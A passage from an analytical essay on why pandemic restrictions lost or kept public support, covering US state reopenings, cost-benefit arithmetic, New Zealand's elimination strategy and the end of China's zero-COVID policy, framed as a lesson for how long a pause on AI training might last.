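States with large Black populations eased restrictions earlier, even though Black Americans were dying at about twice the rate of white Americans. The difference was mostly among Republican governors, who eased 9.2 days earlier in these states. Democratic governors eased 2.1 days earlier, which could be due to chance. Adolph and colleagues suggest that governors may have taken the epidemic less seriously because of who was dying, though they acknowledge that they can't determine motives with their method. Their main model also doesn't account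 for region, and many of the states with large Black populations are in the South. Still, the finding fits a general worry that a restriction is easier to drop when the people it protects have little influence over the person who can drop it.

More surprisingly, they found no evidence that economic conditions affected the timing. Adding unemployment claims, dependence on tourism or reliance on sales tax to the model did not remove the party gap. Economic pain may still have mattered, because the model explains only why some states moved before others and can't measure pressure that all of them felt at once. Unemployment had surged everywhere, and within about five weeks every state had begun to reopen, under governors of both parties.

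Elections may have added to the pressure. Adolph and colleagues think Trump's push for a quick return to normal may have reflected worry about the stock market and the November vote. In *Electoral Concerns Reduce Restrictive Measures During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Massimo Pulejo and Pablo Querubín compared how strict countries' rules were with how soon their next election was due. Most election dates were set before the pandemic, which happened to reach governments at different points in their terms. They found that leaders who could run again imposed milder restrictions the closer the election was. Later studies of elections and COVID rules have reached conflicting results, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A four- or five-year pause on AI training would have to survive at least one election in most democracies.

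### Weighing deaths against output

Economists usually compare lives with money using the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people spend on small reductions in their own risk of dying. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use. It doesn't measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person.

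With this number it is easy to work out when a restriction breaks even. If a month of restrictions costs a state $5 billion, then

$5 billion / $10 million per death = 500 deaths

and the restrictions are worth their cost if they avert more than 500 deaths. Georgia had recorded 894 deaths in total by 24 April, so a figure of 500 a month would have been neither obviously out of reach nor obviously within it.

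Most people who died of COVID-19 were old, and some economists would value each remaining year of life instead of each life. If a person with 40 years left is valued at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. A person with ten years left is then valued at $2.5 million, and the break-even rises to 2,000 deaths. Economists often also discount later years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, ten years are worth about 37 per cent as much as 40, so the value per person is $3.7 million and the break-even is about 1,350 deaths.

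So the same month of restrictions could pass or fail a cost-benefit test depending on a choice that is partly ethical. The case for adjusting for age is that a policy that gives someone 40 more years does more good than one that gives someone ten. The case against is that many people think an old person's death matters as much as anyone's, and that older people don't necessarily pay less to avoid risk. They have fewer years to protect, but they often have more savings and less reason to keep them.

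A break-even calculation treats the cost and the number of deaths as fixed, but in an epidemic both depend on how people behave. Martin Eichenbaum, Sergio Rebelo and Mathias Trabandt modelled this in *The Macroeconomics of Epidemics* (2020). They started with a standard epidemic model, in which susceptible people become infected and then recover or die, and let shopping and working spread the virus. People in the model know this, so they shop and work less as infections rise. This causes a recession even without a government order, but it also reduces deaths.

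Infected people in the model still go out too much, because they ignore most of the harm this does to others. The government can correct for this with restrictions, which the model represents as a tax on consumption. The best simple version of the policy deepens the recession but saves roughly half a million American lives. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $5 trillion, a little under a quarter of US annual output at the time.

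Simpler calculations often attribute the whole fall in output to the lockdown, and so does the break-even above if its $5 billion is the state's total loss for the month. If people would have stayed at home anyway, much of that loss would have occurred without the order, and lifting the order would not reverse it.

### Fear of the virus and the cost of the orders

Goolsbee and Syverson tried to measure how much of the loss the orders caused. They used phone location data to count customer visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries. Visits fell by about 60 per cent between the start of March and mid-April 2020.

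Goolsbee and Syverson estimated that stay-at-home orders accounted for only about 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall in customer visits. They compared similar businesses in the same commuting zone on opposite sides of a legal border. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under an order while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the river in Iowa, were not, and visits fell on both sides. A simple comparison of places with and without orders suggests that an order cut visits by about half, which is too high because a bad outbreak both frightens customers and prompts officials to issue orders.

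Other evidence in the paper points to fear. Visits fell more in counties with more deaths, and customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry. Visits rose by about 5 per cent when states and counties repealed their orders, compared with a fall of about 8 per cent when the orders began. Gupta and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in movement data. Large declines came before the stay-at-home orders, and most of the recovery came before the official reopenings.

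The method could miss part of the effect. If an order in Illinois alarmed people in Iowa, both sides of the border would lose customers and the comparison would treat the loss as voluntary. It also counts only customer visits, which leaves out factories. Goolsbee and Syverson mention a study of employment that attributed 60 per cent of the jobs lost to state distancing policy, although the losses may have begun before the policies did. Equitable Growth's *COVID-19 lockdown policy in the United States* also argues, based on the spending of 6 million households, that business restrictions deterred a large majority of consumers from risky behaviour. The orders may therefore account for more than 7 of the 60 points, but fear clearly caused much of the damage.

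Reopening brought back little of the lost spending. Equitable Growth's *New research finds enhanced U.S. social insurance will be necessary* describes a comparison of Colorado and New Mexico by economists at Opportunity Insights, a research group. The two states had issued stay-at-home orders within days of each other. Colorado partially reopened on 1 May and New Mexico on 16 May, but spending in the two states was indistinguishable in between. The same economists matched five states that reopened by 27 April with similar states that had not. Reopening raised the share of small businesses open by about 3 percentage points and spending by about 1.4 points.

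Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reached a similar figure using different card data. Liberty Street Economics' *Did State Reopenings Increase Consumer Spending?* (2020) estimates that reopening raised total spending by about 2 per cent after two weeks, a marginally statistically significant result. Restaurant spending rose by about 10 per cent after six weeks, while grocery spending fell because people were cooking less.

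Restaurant owners therefore had good reason to blame the orders for their losses, even though the orders accounted for much less of the decline in the economy as a whole. Reopening didn't rescue every restaurant. Hugh Acheson, a chef with three fine-dining restaurants in Georgia, told the Associated Press that opening would not pay if only 25 people came to dinner.

People can easily blame a rule for costs that the danger causes, because both arrive in the same few weeks and the governor can remove only the rule. Trump insisted that distancing policy, not the virus, was holding back the recovery. A governor who lifted an order on this reasoning would give up whatever protection it provided and gain perhaps 2 per cent more spending. This mistake makes a restriction more likely to be lifted than its real cost warrants.

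It also lowers the break-even point. If the orders caused 7 of every 60 dollars lost, they account for about $580 million of the $5 billion and would need to avert only 58 deaths a month. But the benefit shrinks too, because people who stay at home out of fear avoid infection with or without an order. Only the additional deaths that the orders avert count towards the 58. The role of fear therefore doesn't show that the orders were useless. Chicago Booth reports that Syverson himself sees a sound economic case for restrictions, because people take care only as far as it benefits themselves.

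These estimates come from the first months of the pandemic, when fear was high. As fear faded, more people would have gone out if the rules had allowed it, so the rules would have accounted for a growing share of the remaining economic cost. The complaint that the restrictions were doing the damage was therefore probably least accurate in April 2020, when the protests began, and became more accurate the longer the restrictions lasted.

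### Federal relief

During the shutdown, Congress approved payments of $1,200 to individuals earning under $75,000, and by the end of May the government had sent $267 billion to nearly 160 million people. Congress also raised unemployment benefits and offered small businesses more than $500 billion in loans, which they didn't have to repay if they kept enough of their staff.

Most of the April payments arrived on the 15th, and within two days spending in the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods had jumped by about 25 percentage points. The money must have relieved some of the pressure on governors, since people who can pay the rent have less reason to demand that their workplace reopen. It also meant that people worried about the virus could better afford to stay off work. A Georgia yoga-studio worker and bartender told the Associated Press that it was fine not to have been called back yet,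 because the virus was still too much of a threat.

Little of the money reached the businesses that had lost their customers. People spent it largely on durable goods, while spending on in-person services stayed more than 50 per cent below its earlier level. The Opportunity Insights economists estimated that the loans raised employment at eligible firms by at most 2 percentage points. Small-business owners were among those pressing Republican governors hardest to reopen, and compensation does less to protect a restriction when it misses the people campaigning against it.

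It is hard to tell whether relief delayed reopening at all, because the federal government paid people in every state on the same terms at the same time, leaving no states without relief for comparison. South Carolina began easing restrictions five days after the deposits arrived, so the money wasn't enough to stop a governor who wanted to reopen. State governments also kept losing revenue while their economies were depressed, regardless of what households received.

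### Limits on emergency powers

The backlash continued in state legislatures after the orders ended. Between January 2021 and 20 May 2022, legislators introduced 1,531 bills on public health emergency powers and enacted 191 of them, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research's *Tracking Public Health Authority Changes from 2021 & 2022 Legislative Sessions* (2023). Twenty-five states passed 65 laws that limited emergency authority, while 12 states passed 17 laws that strengthened public health. Legislators introduced more than five times as many bills to limit authority as to expand it, though bills to expand it passed slightly more often (16.7 per cent against 12.1 per cent).

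A narrower count covers only laws that limit the emergency orders of governors and state health officials. Such laws were in effect in 21 states, according to *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders* (Moran-McCabe and Baumle, 2022). In 14 of those states, legislators had limited the powers of the governor, state agencies and local officials alike (Center for Public Health Law Research, 2022). An earlier review of the new laws, reported by Medical Xpress (2021), found that at least 16 states had restricted health officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation. Much of that legislation took effect while hospital admissions in some areas were nearing their highest level of the pandemic.

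Many of the laws deal with how long an emergency can last and who can extend it. Utah limited how many days orders can last, and North Dakota required elected officials to approve health officers' actions. Route Fifty's *These 8 States Passed Legislation to Limit Public Health Officials' Authority* (2021) reports that Ohio's Republican legislature overrode Republican governor Mike DeWine's veto of a law that ends any public health emergency after 90 days unless legislators extend it.

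A reasonable argument for such limits is that emergency powers let one official impose large costs without a vote, and a legislature that has to renew an order shares responsibility for it. But an order that once continued until the governor lifted it now ends after 90 days unless a majority of legislators votes to extend it. The next Ohio governor who wants a long precautionary restriction will have to win that vote every time the period runs out, while the costs are mounting.

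## New Zealand's elimination policy, 2020 to 2021

On 26 March 2020 New Zealand entered one of the world's strictest lockdowns. That October the governing Labour Party won 50 per cent of the vote, up from 37 per cent in 2017, and an outright majority in parliament. This is the clearest case from the pandemic of a severe restriction keeping its support, in large part because most New Zealanders spent little time in lockdown.

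### Elimination and the alert levels

Most Western governments aimed for mitigation, letting the virus circulate but slowly enough for hospitals to cope. Under mitigation, a government tightens the rules as the epidemic grows and holds the most disruptive ones, such as closing schools, in reserve. Under elimination, it starts with its harshest measures to bring local transmission to zero, then relies on border controls to keep the virus out. *Elimination could be the optimal response strategy for covid-19*, a 2020 article by Michael Baker, Nick Wilson and Tony Blakely, made the case for elimination and noted that New Zealand had explicitly chosen it.

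On 21 March 2020 the government published a scale of four alert levels, each tied to a description of the outbreak.

| Level | State of the outbreak | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contained | No restrictions inside the country |
| 2 | Contained, but local spread remains a risk | Limits on gatherings |
| 3 | High risk that it is not contained | Travel only for set purposes, strict limits on gatherings |
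| 4 | Probably not contained | Essential travel only, no gatherings |

The descriptions contained no numbers, so Cabinet had plenty of discretion. As in New York, the authority that wrote the criteria also applied them. Ministers took advice from the Director-General of Health, Ashley Bloomfield, and also weighed the economic damage and how willing people still were to comply. But everyone could see from the scale what the next step down would allow, and Cabinet usually announced in advance when it would review the level.

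The country moved down to level 3 on 27 April, level 2 on 13 May and level 1 on 8 June, but the border stayed shut. The government had closed it on 19 March to almost everyone except citizens and residents, and soon required anyone who arrived to spend 14 days in a quarantine hotel. Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, count 709 days of full closure, ending in February 2022.

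### Why support lasted

The first lockdown lasted about seven weeks at levels 3 and 4, and output fell by about 12 per cent in the June quarter. But once the virus had stopped spreading locally, the government could lift nearly every domestic rule without setting off another wave, which it couldn't have done if it had only slowed the virus. From June, New Zealanders went back to offices, restaurants and full stadiums. Output rose by about 14 per cent in the September quarter, roughly cancelling the fall.

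When the virus returned, the government imposed restrictions again on a smaller scale. On 11 August 2020 four cases of unknown origin appeared in Auckland, the first in 102 days, and the city went to level 3 the next day. Between June 2020 and August 2021 Auckland spent about four weeks in total at level 3, while the rest of the country spent none.

People therefore went through a few hard weeks and then got back something they could enjoy every day. They could also compare their country with others. By July 2021 New Zealand had recorded 5 COVID-19 deaths per million people, against 1,866 in the United States and 1,879 in the United Kingdom, according to *Syndemics, Infodemics, and How the Severity of COVID-19 Was Aggravated*. In the illustrative model of a restriction's lifespan, c fell close to zero for most residents after June 2020, so little was left to grow. It is hard to think of an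 equivalent for a pause on AI training.

Compliance also had less time to decline because lockdowns were short. In the first week of level 4, Google's location data showed visits to shops and leisure venues down by about 90 per cent, though the law had closed nearly all of them. At the slower of the rates of decline measured in other countries, about 9 per cent a month, a seven-week lockdown would lose roughly a seventh of its effect. According to The Spinoff's *Covid-19 Royal Commission releases first report* (2024), the Royal Commission that reviewed the response attributed high compliance to trust in government and social cohesion. Churches, sports clubs and iwi (Māori tribes) delivered food and medicine to people who couldn't go out.

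The border rule was the only severe restriction that stayed in place throughout, and it harmed fewer people than the others did. Tourism businesses lost their foreign customers. About 80,000 New Zealanders were temporarily abroad when the pandemic began, and another 800,000 lived overseas permanently. All were entitled to come home, but they had to compete for rooms in 32 quarantine facilities. Some missed funerals or a parent's last days because of a booking system that many likened to a "cruel lottery". These people suffered severe losses, but they were scattered around the world and badly placed to organise a protest in Wellington. A restriction may be easier to keep when the people it harms have little influence.

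### The wage subsidy

Inside the country, the government compensated people mainly through their employers. A firm that had lost, or expected to lose, 30 per cent of its revenue could claim a flat sum for each employee it kept on. This was initially NZ$585.80 a week for a full-time worker, paid as a 12-week lump sum. The subsidy covered more than half of the country's workers in 2020. Over the pandemic it cost NZ$18 billion, about NZ$3,500 for every resident, and was the largest item of spending in the response.

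Unlike most US relief, the scheme reached the businesses that had lost their customers. It missed people whose work was too irregular to qualify and people whose employers closed or laid them off without applying. Its effect on compliance is unknown because it began with the lockdown and covered the whole country, but research elsewhere suggests that income support improves it.

Some of the policy's cost came later. The Commission's first report praised the speed of the subsidy but found that the generosity and length of the overall economic response had slowed the recovery. Its second report found no sizeable part of the stimulus that ministers had reviewed or cancelled once more stimulus had become undesirable, according to The Spinoff's *Covid-19 inquiry makes final findings on spending, mandates and lockdowns*, though the Treasury was still advising them in late 2021 to "stay the course".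 Borrowing to compensate people moves part of a restriction's cost to the years after it has ended, when the cost can no longer weaken support for the restriction but can still hurt the government responsible. Labour's vote fell to 27 per cent in 2023, when the cost of living was voters' main complaint, though inflation had other causes too.

### Elimination and mitigation compared

The best-known claim that elimination was better all round comes from a short comment in The Lancet, *SARS-CoV-2 elimination, not mitigation, creates best outcomes for health, the economy* (Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues, 2021). It compared members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over the first 12 months of the pandemic. It classed five countries as aiming for elimination (Australia, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea) and the other 32 as aiming for mitigation.

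Deaths per million were about 25 times lower in the elimination group. Its output had returned to its pre-pandemic level by early 2021, while the other countries' output had not. Lockdown rules were also less strict and shorter in the elimination group, according to the Oxford index, which the comment used to measure lost liberty. That index mostly scores rules on people inside a country, so it barely measures the liberty lost by a New Zealander stuck in London. Oliu-Barton and colleagues acknowledged that these comparisons did not prove that the strategy caused the better outcomes.

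The elimination group in the Lancet comparison is a tiny sample of five countries. Four are islands, and the fifth, South Korea, is effectively one because its only land border is closed. Boyd and colleagues also dispute whether three of the five belong in the group. Iceland never really shut out European tourists, Japanese experts have explained why their country did not pursue elimination, and South Korea's government does not seem to have ever stated it as a goal. Without those three, only Australia and New Zealand remain.

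Boyd and colleagues looked at 193 countries and counted five as clearly pursuing elimination: Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Taiwan and China, which used much harsher controls. Age-adjusted excess mortality, meaning deaths above what past trends would predict, averaged −2.1 per 100,000 over 2020 and 2021 in those five countries and 166.5 in the rest. But islands in general had much lower excess mortality than other countries, at 64.8 against 194.3. Longer border closures were associated with lower excess mortality among islands that fully closed their borders (a correlation of −0.62), but there was almost no relationship among other countries.

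Even the result for islands is uncertain. In the 19 islands with data on government corruption, the length of the border closure was no longer a statistically significant predictor after adjusting for corruption. Well-run countries may have closed their borders for longer and also done everything else better. Of the seven places with fewer deaths than expected over the two years, only New Zealand and Taiwan had pursued elimination in the strict sense.

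The economic claim is weaker than the health claim. Boyd and colleagues found no consistent link between border closures and growth across all countries, which is some evidence against the idea that closing a border ruins an economy. Among the richest third of countries, however, those with long closures grew less than those with short ones or none. *The impact of government responses to the COVID-19 pandemic on GDP growth*, which compared 44 countries in 2020, found that elimination countries lost less growth for a given tightening of the rules, but also that they may have chosen elimination because their circumstances made it cheap.

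The objection about islands is largely right as a warning to other countries. *Is SARS-CoV-2 elimination or mitigation best?* (Martignoni, Arino and Hurford, 2024) uses modelling to reach a similar view, that the better strategy depends on the region and the disease. Vietnam is a partial exception, because it has long land borders but had recorded only 0.9 deaths per million by July 2021. The objection matters less for explaining why New Zealanders kept supporting the policy. The sea made the border rule hard to evade, so a short lockdown could eliminate the virus and people got their ordinary lives back. In a country that kept reimporting the virus, the same lockdown would have brought a much shorter return to ordinary life.

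### Delta and the Auckland lockdown

On 17 August 2021 health officials found a case of the more transmissible Delta variant in Auckland, and the whole country went to level 4 that night. Only about a fifth of New Zealanders had received two vaccine doses. Most of the country left lockdown after three weeks, but Auckland's lasted 107 days.

At first, the method seemed likely to work again. *COVID-19 Response 13 September Review of Alert Level Settings* (2021), a Cabinet paper from the prime minister's department (DPMC), reported 955 cases since the outbreak began but only 33 in the latest 24 hours. Newstalk ZB reported that health officials believed cases had peaked on 28 August and elimination was still possible. But new cases never reached zero, and by mid-October it was clear that this outbreak would not end as the earlier ones had.

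Jacinda Ardern, the prime minister, signalled a change of approach on 4 October without clearly saying what goal would replace elimination. The Commission heard that ministers were reluctant to announce the end of elimination because they feared how the public would react once the virus was established. The policy's success had made it awkward to end. Meanwhile, Aucklanders were still living under the elimination strategy's rules.

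Government documents from 2020 suggest that ministers had always meant to keep the elimination policy until about 90 per cent of every population group was vaccinated. On 22 October 2021 the government publicly set a target of vaccinating 90 per cent of eligible people in every health district, after which a "traffic light" system based on vaccination would replace the alert levels. A month later Ardern announced that the whole country would switch on the night of 2 December, before many districts had reached the target. Two days after that announcement, the Ministry of Health warned that an early December switch could put vulnerable Māori at greater risk, NZ Herald reported.

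That formally loosened the target, but only by a few percentage points, and the original may have been stricter than necessary. The Australian states of Victoria and New South Wales ended their lockdowns at lower vaccination rates without an associated rise in cases.

### What lasted too long

The Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned reported twice, under commissioners with different sympathies. Labour set up the first phase, chaired by Tony Blakely, who had argued for elimination in 2020. The coalition that replaced Labour ordered a second phase with new commissioners, and several former Labour ministers refused to appear at its public hearings. *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the Commission's second report, also concludes that elimination saved many lives and that the response was good overall. Because rival governments chose the two panels, their agreement is stronger evidence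 than either report alone.

Both reports criticize how the elimination policy ended. The government had 14 months between the first lockdown and the Delta outbreak to prepare another strategy, and didn't use them well. Officials should have begun work on suppression, which means holding infections down without aiming for zero, much earlier in 2021, according to RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026). When ministers decided to end the Auckland lockdown, the replacement system wasn't ready, so people stayed under the old rules until it was.

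How much longer the restrictions lasted than they should have depends on which one is in question:

- Auckland's level 4 ran five days past the date in Bloomfield's interim advice, from 16 to 21 September. Press accounts of the second report give four, five or six days.
- Lower restrictions might have been possible in Auckland for four to six weeks in October and November, had a new strategy been ready. The second report doubts that this would have changed overall outcomes much, though it accepts that it could have mattered a great deal to some people and businesses.
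- The boundary around Auckland stayed closed for about two weeks after the traffic light system began. Bloomfield told a parliamentary committee that public health did not justify the delay, as Palmer (2021), in *Auckland boundary two-week delay 'not material in terms of the risk'*, reported.
- The vaccine mandate for border workers was still in force almost two months after unvaccinated holders of residence visas could enter the country. The Ministry of Health recommended ending the mandate for health workers on 29 August 2022, and the government took until 26 September.

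The vaccination requirements that the government adopted as its way out of lockdowns provoked the worst backlash. In February 2022, two months after the Auckland lockdown ended, protesters occupied the grounds of Parliament. Gabel (2026), in *Ardern responds to criticism from Royal Commission's final report into Covid response*, puts their number at around 3,000 and describes a violent clash with police on the 23rd day. The protesters had several grievances, but were chiefly angry about the vaccination requirements.

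Vaccine mandates came to cover nearly 40 per cent of the workforce (Hunt 2026, *Covid-19 Inquiry finds government's response slow, but balanced*). They were a small burden for most workers, but someone who refused could lose a career. In July 2024, almost 25 per cent of education workers who had declined vaccination were out of employment, compared with 11 per cent of those vaccinated early. Unlike a lockdown, which burdens everybody, a mandate places nearly all of its burden on a minority with a shared grievance. Ending one restriction can therefore create a smaller one that attracts fiercer opposition.

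### Erosion or planned exit

Support for the lockdown did weaken in Auckland. Some people broke the rules because they thought the lockdown was no longer stopping the virus, and the strain on residents was a major factor in ministers' decision to end it. Chris Hipkins, the minister in charge of the COVID-19 response, later said, "We lost the room in Auckland" (Shepparton News). There is no good measure of how far compliance fell, so we can't rule out that fatigue helped Delta spread.

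Still, elimination ended mostly as the government had planned, although Delta forced it to end early. Ministers had tied elimination to vaccination in 2020, and by the end of 2021 more than 80 per cent of New Zealanders had had two doses. By the standard the government had chosen in advance, infection had become less dangerous. The death figures support this. COVID-19 has caused or contributed to an estimated 5,500 deaths in New Zealand, nearly all after elimination ended, but Boyd and colleagues note that total deaths since the start of the pandemic stayed below the expected number until April 2023. Erosion explains why elimination ended a few percentage points short of the vaccination target, and perhaps why it ended some weeks sooner than it otherwise would have.

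The larger failure was keeping several restrictions after the reasons for them had gone. Ministers have little incentive to plan for the end of a popular restriction, and a vaccination target sets the conditions for ending the policy without providing a plan in case it fails first. The second report recommends that any future government present elimination as temporary from the start.

In July 2026 the government accepted all 63 of the Commission's recommendations in some form, but only 21 in full. It promised to publish the advice behind any major decision affecting individual rights within five working days in a future pandemic, according to the National Party's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026). This would let the public find out within a week if a lockdown had outlasted the health advice for it, but unlike Ohio's 90-day limit on emergencies, the promise sets no end date.

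## China's zero-COVID policy and its end in December 2022

China also pursued elimination, but its leaders never published a condition for ending the policy, whereas New Zealand's ministers tied the end of theirs to vaccination. From 23 January 2020, China's government tried to stamp out every outbreak on the mainland. It kept the rules at close to full force until 11 November 2022 and had dropped nearly all of them by 7 December.

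### How the government enforced it

Under zero-COVID, the authorities tested the population every two to four days, according to *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China* (Goldberg, Lin and colleagues, 2023). A health code on each person's phone showed whether they could enter shops, offices and trains, and people who missed a test could lose access. Officials sent infected people, their close contacts and the contacts of those contacts to central quarantine facilities. They could also lock down a building, a district or a whole city.

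For two years the policy placed little burden on most people. Asia Society's *Breaking the Chains* notes that particular cities went into lockdown while most of the population lived normally. *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that China's excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 was among the lowest of 74 countries.

The Omicron variant changed this because it spread much faster. If each infected person would infect R others without controls, an outbreak shrinks only when controls prevent more than 1 − 1/R of those infections. Josephine Ma, a South China Morning Post reporter, cites an R of 3.2 for the Delta variant in Guangzhou in 2021. *Age-specific transmission dynamics under suppression control measures during SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2 epidemic* gives 7.9 for Omicron in Shanghai.

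Delta: 1 − 1/3.2 = 69 per cent

Omicron: 1 − 1/7.9 = 87 per cent

To keep an outbreak from growing, the controls could let through no more than 31 per cent of potential infections under Delta, but only 13 per cent under Omicron. Vaccination did little to offset this difference, since a booster of the vaccines used in Shanghai gave only about 17 per cent protection against infection.

Shanghai had been known for closing single streets instead of whole districts. In March 2022 this stopped working, because infections doubled every 3.2 days and 85 per cent of infected people had no symptoms. The authorities began locking the city down on 28 March, but only in mid-April did each infected person infect fewer than one other on average. The lockdown lasted until 1 June.

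### The cost in 2022

Shanghai's output in the second quarter was 13.7 per cent lower than a year earlier, and its industrial output in April was down 61.5 per cent (Fan and Xin, *Shanghai Economy roars back after lockdown*). Officially, the national economy grew by 0.4 per cent that quarter, but BOFIT (2022), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, calculated that it probably shrank.

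China's economy grew 3 per cent in 2022, against a target of around 5.5 per cent. The controls were only part of the reason. Caixin's *China Posts Second-Slowest Annual Economic Growth in Decades* (2023) also cites a debt-ridden property sector and weak demand abroad. Youth unemployment reached a record 19.9 per cent in July, though Global Times' *China's July unemployment falls for 3 consecutive months* (2022) attributes the peak to the graduation season.

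Local governments paid for most of the testing and quarantine. At least 20 of the 31 provincial-level governments disclosed containment spending for 2022, totalling at least 352 billion yuan ($51.6 billion), according to Reuters' *Chinese provinces spent at least $51.6 billion on COVID curbs in 2022*. The budgets include vaccination and subsidies for medical staff and don't show testing costs separately. Guangdong, the province with the largest economy, spent 30.3 billion yuan in 2020 and 71.1 billion in 2022. Its spending grew by about 3.6 per cent a month, somewhat slower than the 5 per cent in the illustrative model of a restriction's lifespan.

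The 352 billion yuan was only about 0.3 per cent of national output, so lost production was a far bigger cost than testing. But the expense came when local governments were short of money. Their income from land sales fell from 2.3 per cent of national output in 2021 to an estimated 1.4 per cent in 2022, according to the IMF's *People’s Republic of China 2022 Article IV Consultation* (2023).

Households received little compensation. The IMF criticised the government for directing economic support to businesses and infrastructure instead of households, and many people used up their savings during lockdowns. Global Voices' *China faces a rough road ahead for ending its zero-COVID policies* (2022) reports that temporary lockdown workers marched in Shanghai in early November to demand overdue wages. Zheng's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid* reports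 that local governments were also failing to pay testing companies and quarantine hotel operators.

### November and December 2022

Local authorities had orders to stick firmly to zero-COVID until the Communist Party's five-yearly congress in October. Li Qiang, who had overseen Shanghai's badly run lockdown as the city's party chief, then rose to second place in the national leadership. Other officials could reasonably conclude that harsh enforcement was safer for their careers than an outbreak.

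On 10 November Xi Jinping, the party leader, chaired a small meeting on relaxing the controls. The next day the government published twenty measures that shortened quarantine, ended compulsory mass testing and the tracing of contacts' contacts, and replaced city-wide lockdowns with closures of smaller areas. But the goal was still to stop the virus spreading, and on 15 November the party's newspaper, People's Daily, defended "dynamic zero" again. In mid-November, migrant workers under lockdown in Guangzhou clashed with police.

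On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, in the far west, killed ten people. Many people believed a lockdown had trapped the residents, which the authorities denied. That weekend crowds in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and other cities called for an end to zero-COVID, and some held up blank sheets of paper to protest against censorship.

Guangzhou and Chongqing lifted most of their restrictions on 1 December. On 7 December the central government issued ten measures that ended mass testing, large lockdowns and compulsory quarantine in central facilities for people with mild or asymptomatic infections. Workers began dismantling testing booths almost immediately.

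Hardly anyone outside the leadership had expected zero-COVID to end in December 2022. In late November, the IMF still assumed China would lift the policy gradually in the second half of 2023, according to ICIS's *IMF urges China to further recalibrate COVID-19 strategy* (2022).

### Protest, money or the virus

Yanzhong Huang, a health policy scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Ma that the protests were the only explanation he had for the abruptness. Before them, he said, the government was still trying to double down, and almost immediately afterwards officials stopped using the term "zero-COVID". Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a party newspaper, told Zheng that the protests had pushed the leadership to move faster. But The Diplomat's *Decoding China’s COVID-19 Policy U-Turn* (2023) argues that the easing began two weeks before the fire and that the protests at most amplified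 it. The state news agency Xinhua also dates the change to the meeting of 10 November, though it suits the party to give the protesters no credit.

Shan Wei, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, emphasised money, telling Ma that many local governments were close to collapse and dropped the rules as soon as the central government signalled that they could. Zheng's sources said that regional leaders, including those of Shanghai and Guangdong, had urged the party to rethink the policy. Economists at the bank Nomura estimated that areas producing over a fifth of China's output were under lockdown in November, more than double October's share.

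Michael Ryan, head of emergencies at the World Health Organization, argued that the government had already lost control of the virus before it eased restrictions. He said cases exploded long before any easing because the controls "in themselves were not stopping the disease" (ABS-CBN's *China Covid explosion began before restrictions eased*). Goldberg and colleagues' estimates support him on the timing. They show infections doubling every 4.7 days between 28 October and 11 November, when the old rules were in force and compulsory testing was frequent. At that rate, daily infections would have risen about 46-fold from 11 November to 7 December without any relaxation.

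Ryan's claim goes too far if it means that lifting the rules made little difference. The doubling time fell to 1.6 days after 7 December. *Estimating the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BF.7 in Beijing* (Leung, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number of people each case infected rose from 1.04 on 11 November to 3.44 a week later, so even the twenty measures may have sped up the spread in the city.

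The explanations fit together fairly well. By November, regaining control of the virus would have required lockdowns like Shanghai's across much of the country, which local governments could no longer afford, so the policy probably could not have lasted more than a few months. The protests best explain why it ended that week. Much of this relies on anonymous sources and inference by outsiders, because the leadership has never published its deliberations.

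### Deaths after the reversal

Goldberg and colleagues estimate that 97 per cent of China's population caught the virus in December, or at least 90 per cent under less favourable assumptions. They modelled the spread from case counts up to 11 November and an online survey on 26 December. The country's disease control agency confirmed only about 81,000 deaths, all in hospitals, between 9 December and 30 January.

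Researchers without access to national death records had to estimate the toll indirectly. In *Excess mortality in Mainland China*, Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed four national estimates of excess deaths by Jha and colleagues; Raphson and Lipsitch; Huang, Li and Yin (*Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2023); and Xiao, Wang and colleagues (*Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, 2023). Du and colleagues estimated only deaths related to COVID-19.

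| Study | Method | Deaths in millions (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, Li and Yin | Internet searches about mourning and funerals | 0.71 |
| Raphson and Lipsitch (urban population) | Obituaries of senior engineers | 0.92 (0.43–1.45) |
| Jha and colleagues | Survey about deaths in the family | 1.35 |
| Du and colleagues (COVID-19 deaths) | Simulation from test results, vaccination and fatality rates | 1.41 (1.14–1.73) |
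| Xiao and colleagues (aged 30 and over) | University obituaries and internet searches | 1.87 (0.71–4.43) |

Fung and colleagues rated all four excess-death studies as having a high risk of bias. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, extrapolated to the whole country from 203 deaths among current and retired staff of three universities. Ioannidis and colleagues projected far fewer deaths, 153,000 to 249,000 in their main scenario, but about a million if everyone became infected, as nearly everyone did.

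The most reliable figures are local. Officials in one Shanghai district registered 20,990 deaths between 7 December and 23 February, when about 7,650 would have been normal. That is very hard to reconcile with a true national toll near the official 81,000.

Even so, zero-COVID probably saved lives overall. Huang, Li and Yin estimate that China had 1.48 million fewer deaths than expected while the policy lasted. Subtracting the deaths in the exit wave leaves about 767,000 lives saved, and better preparation could have saved many more.

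### The time the policy bought

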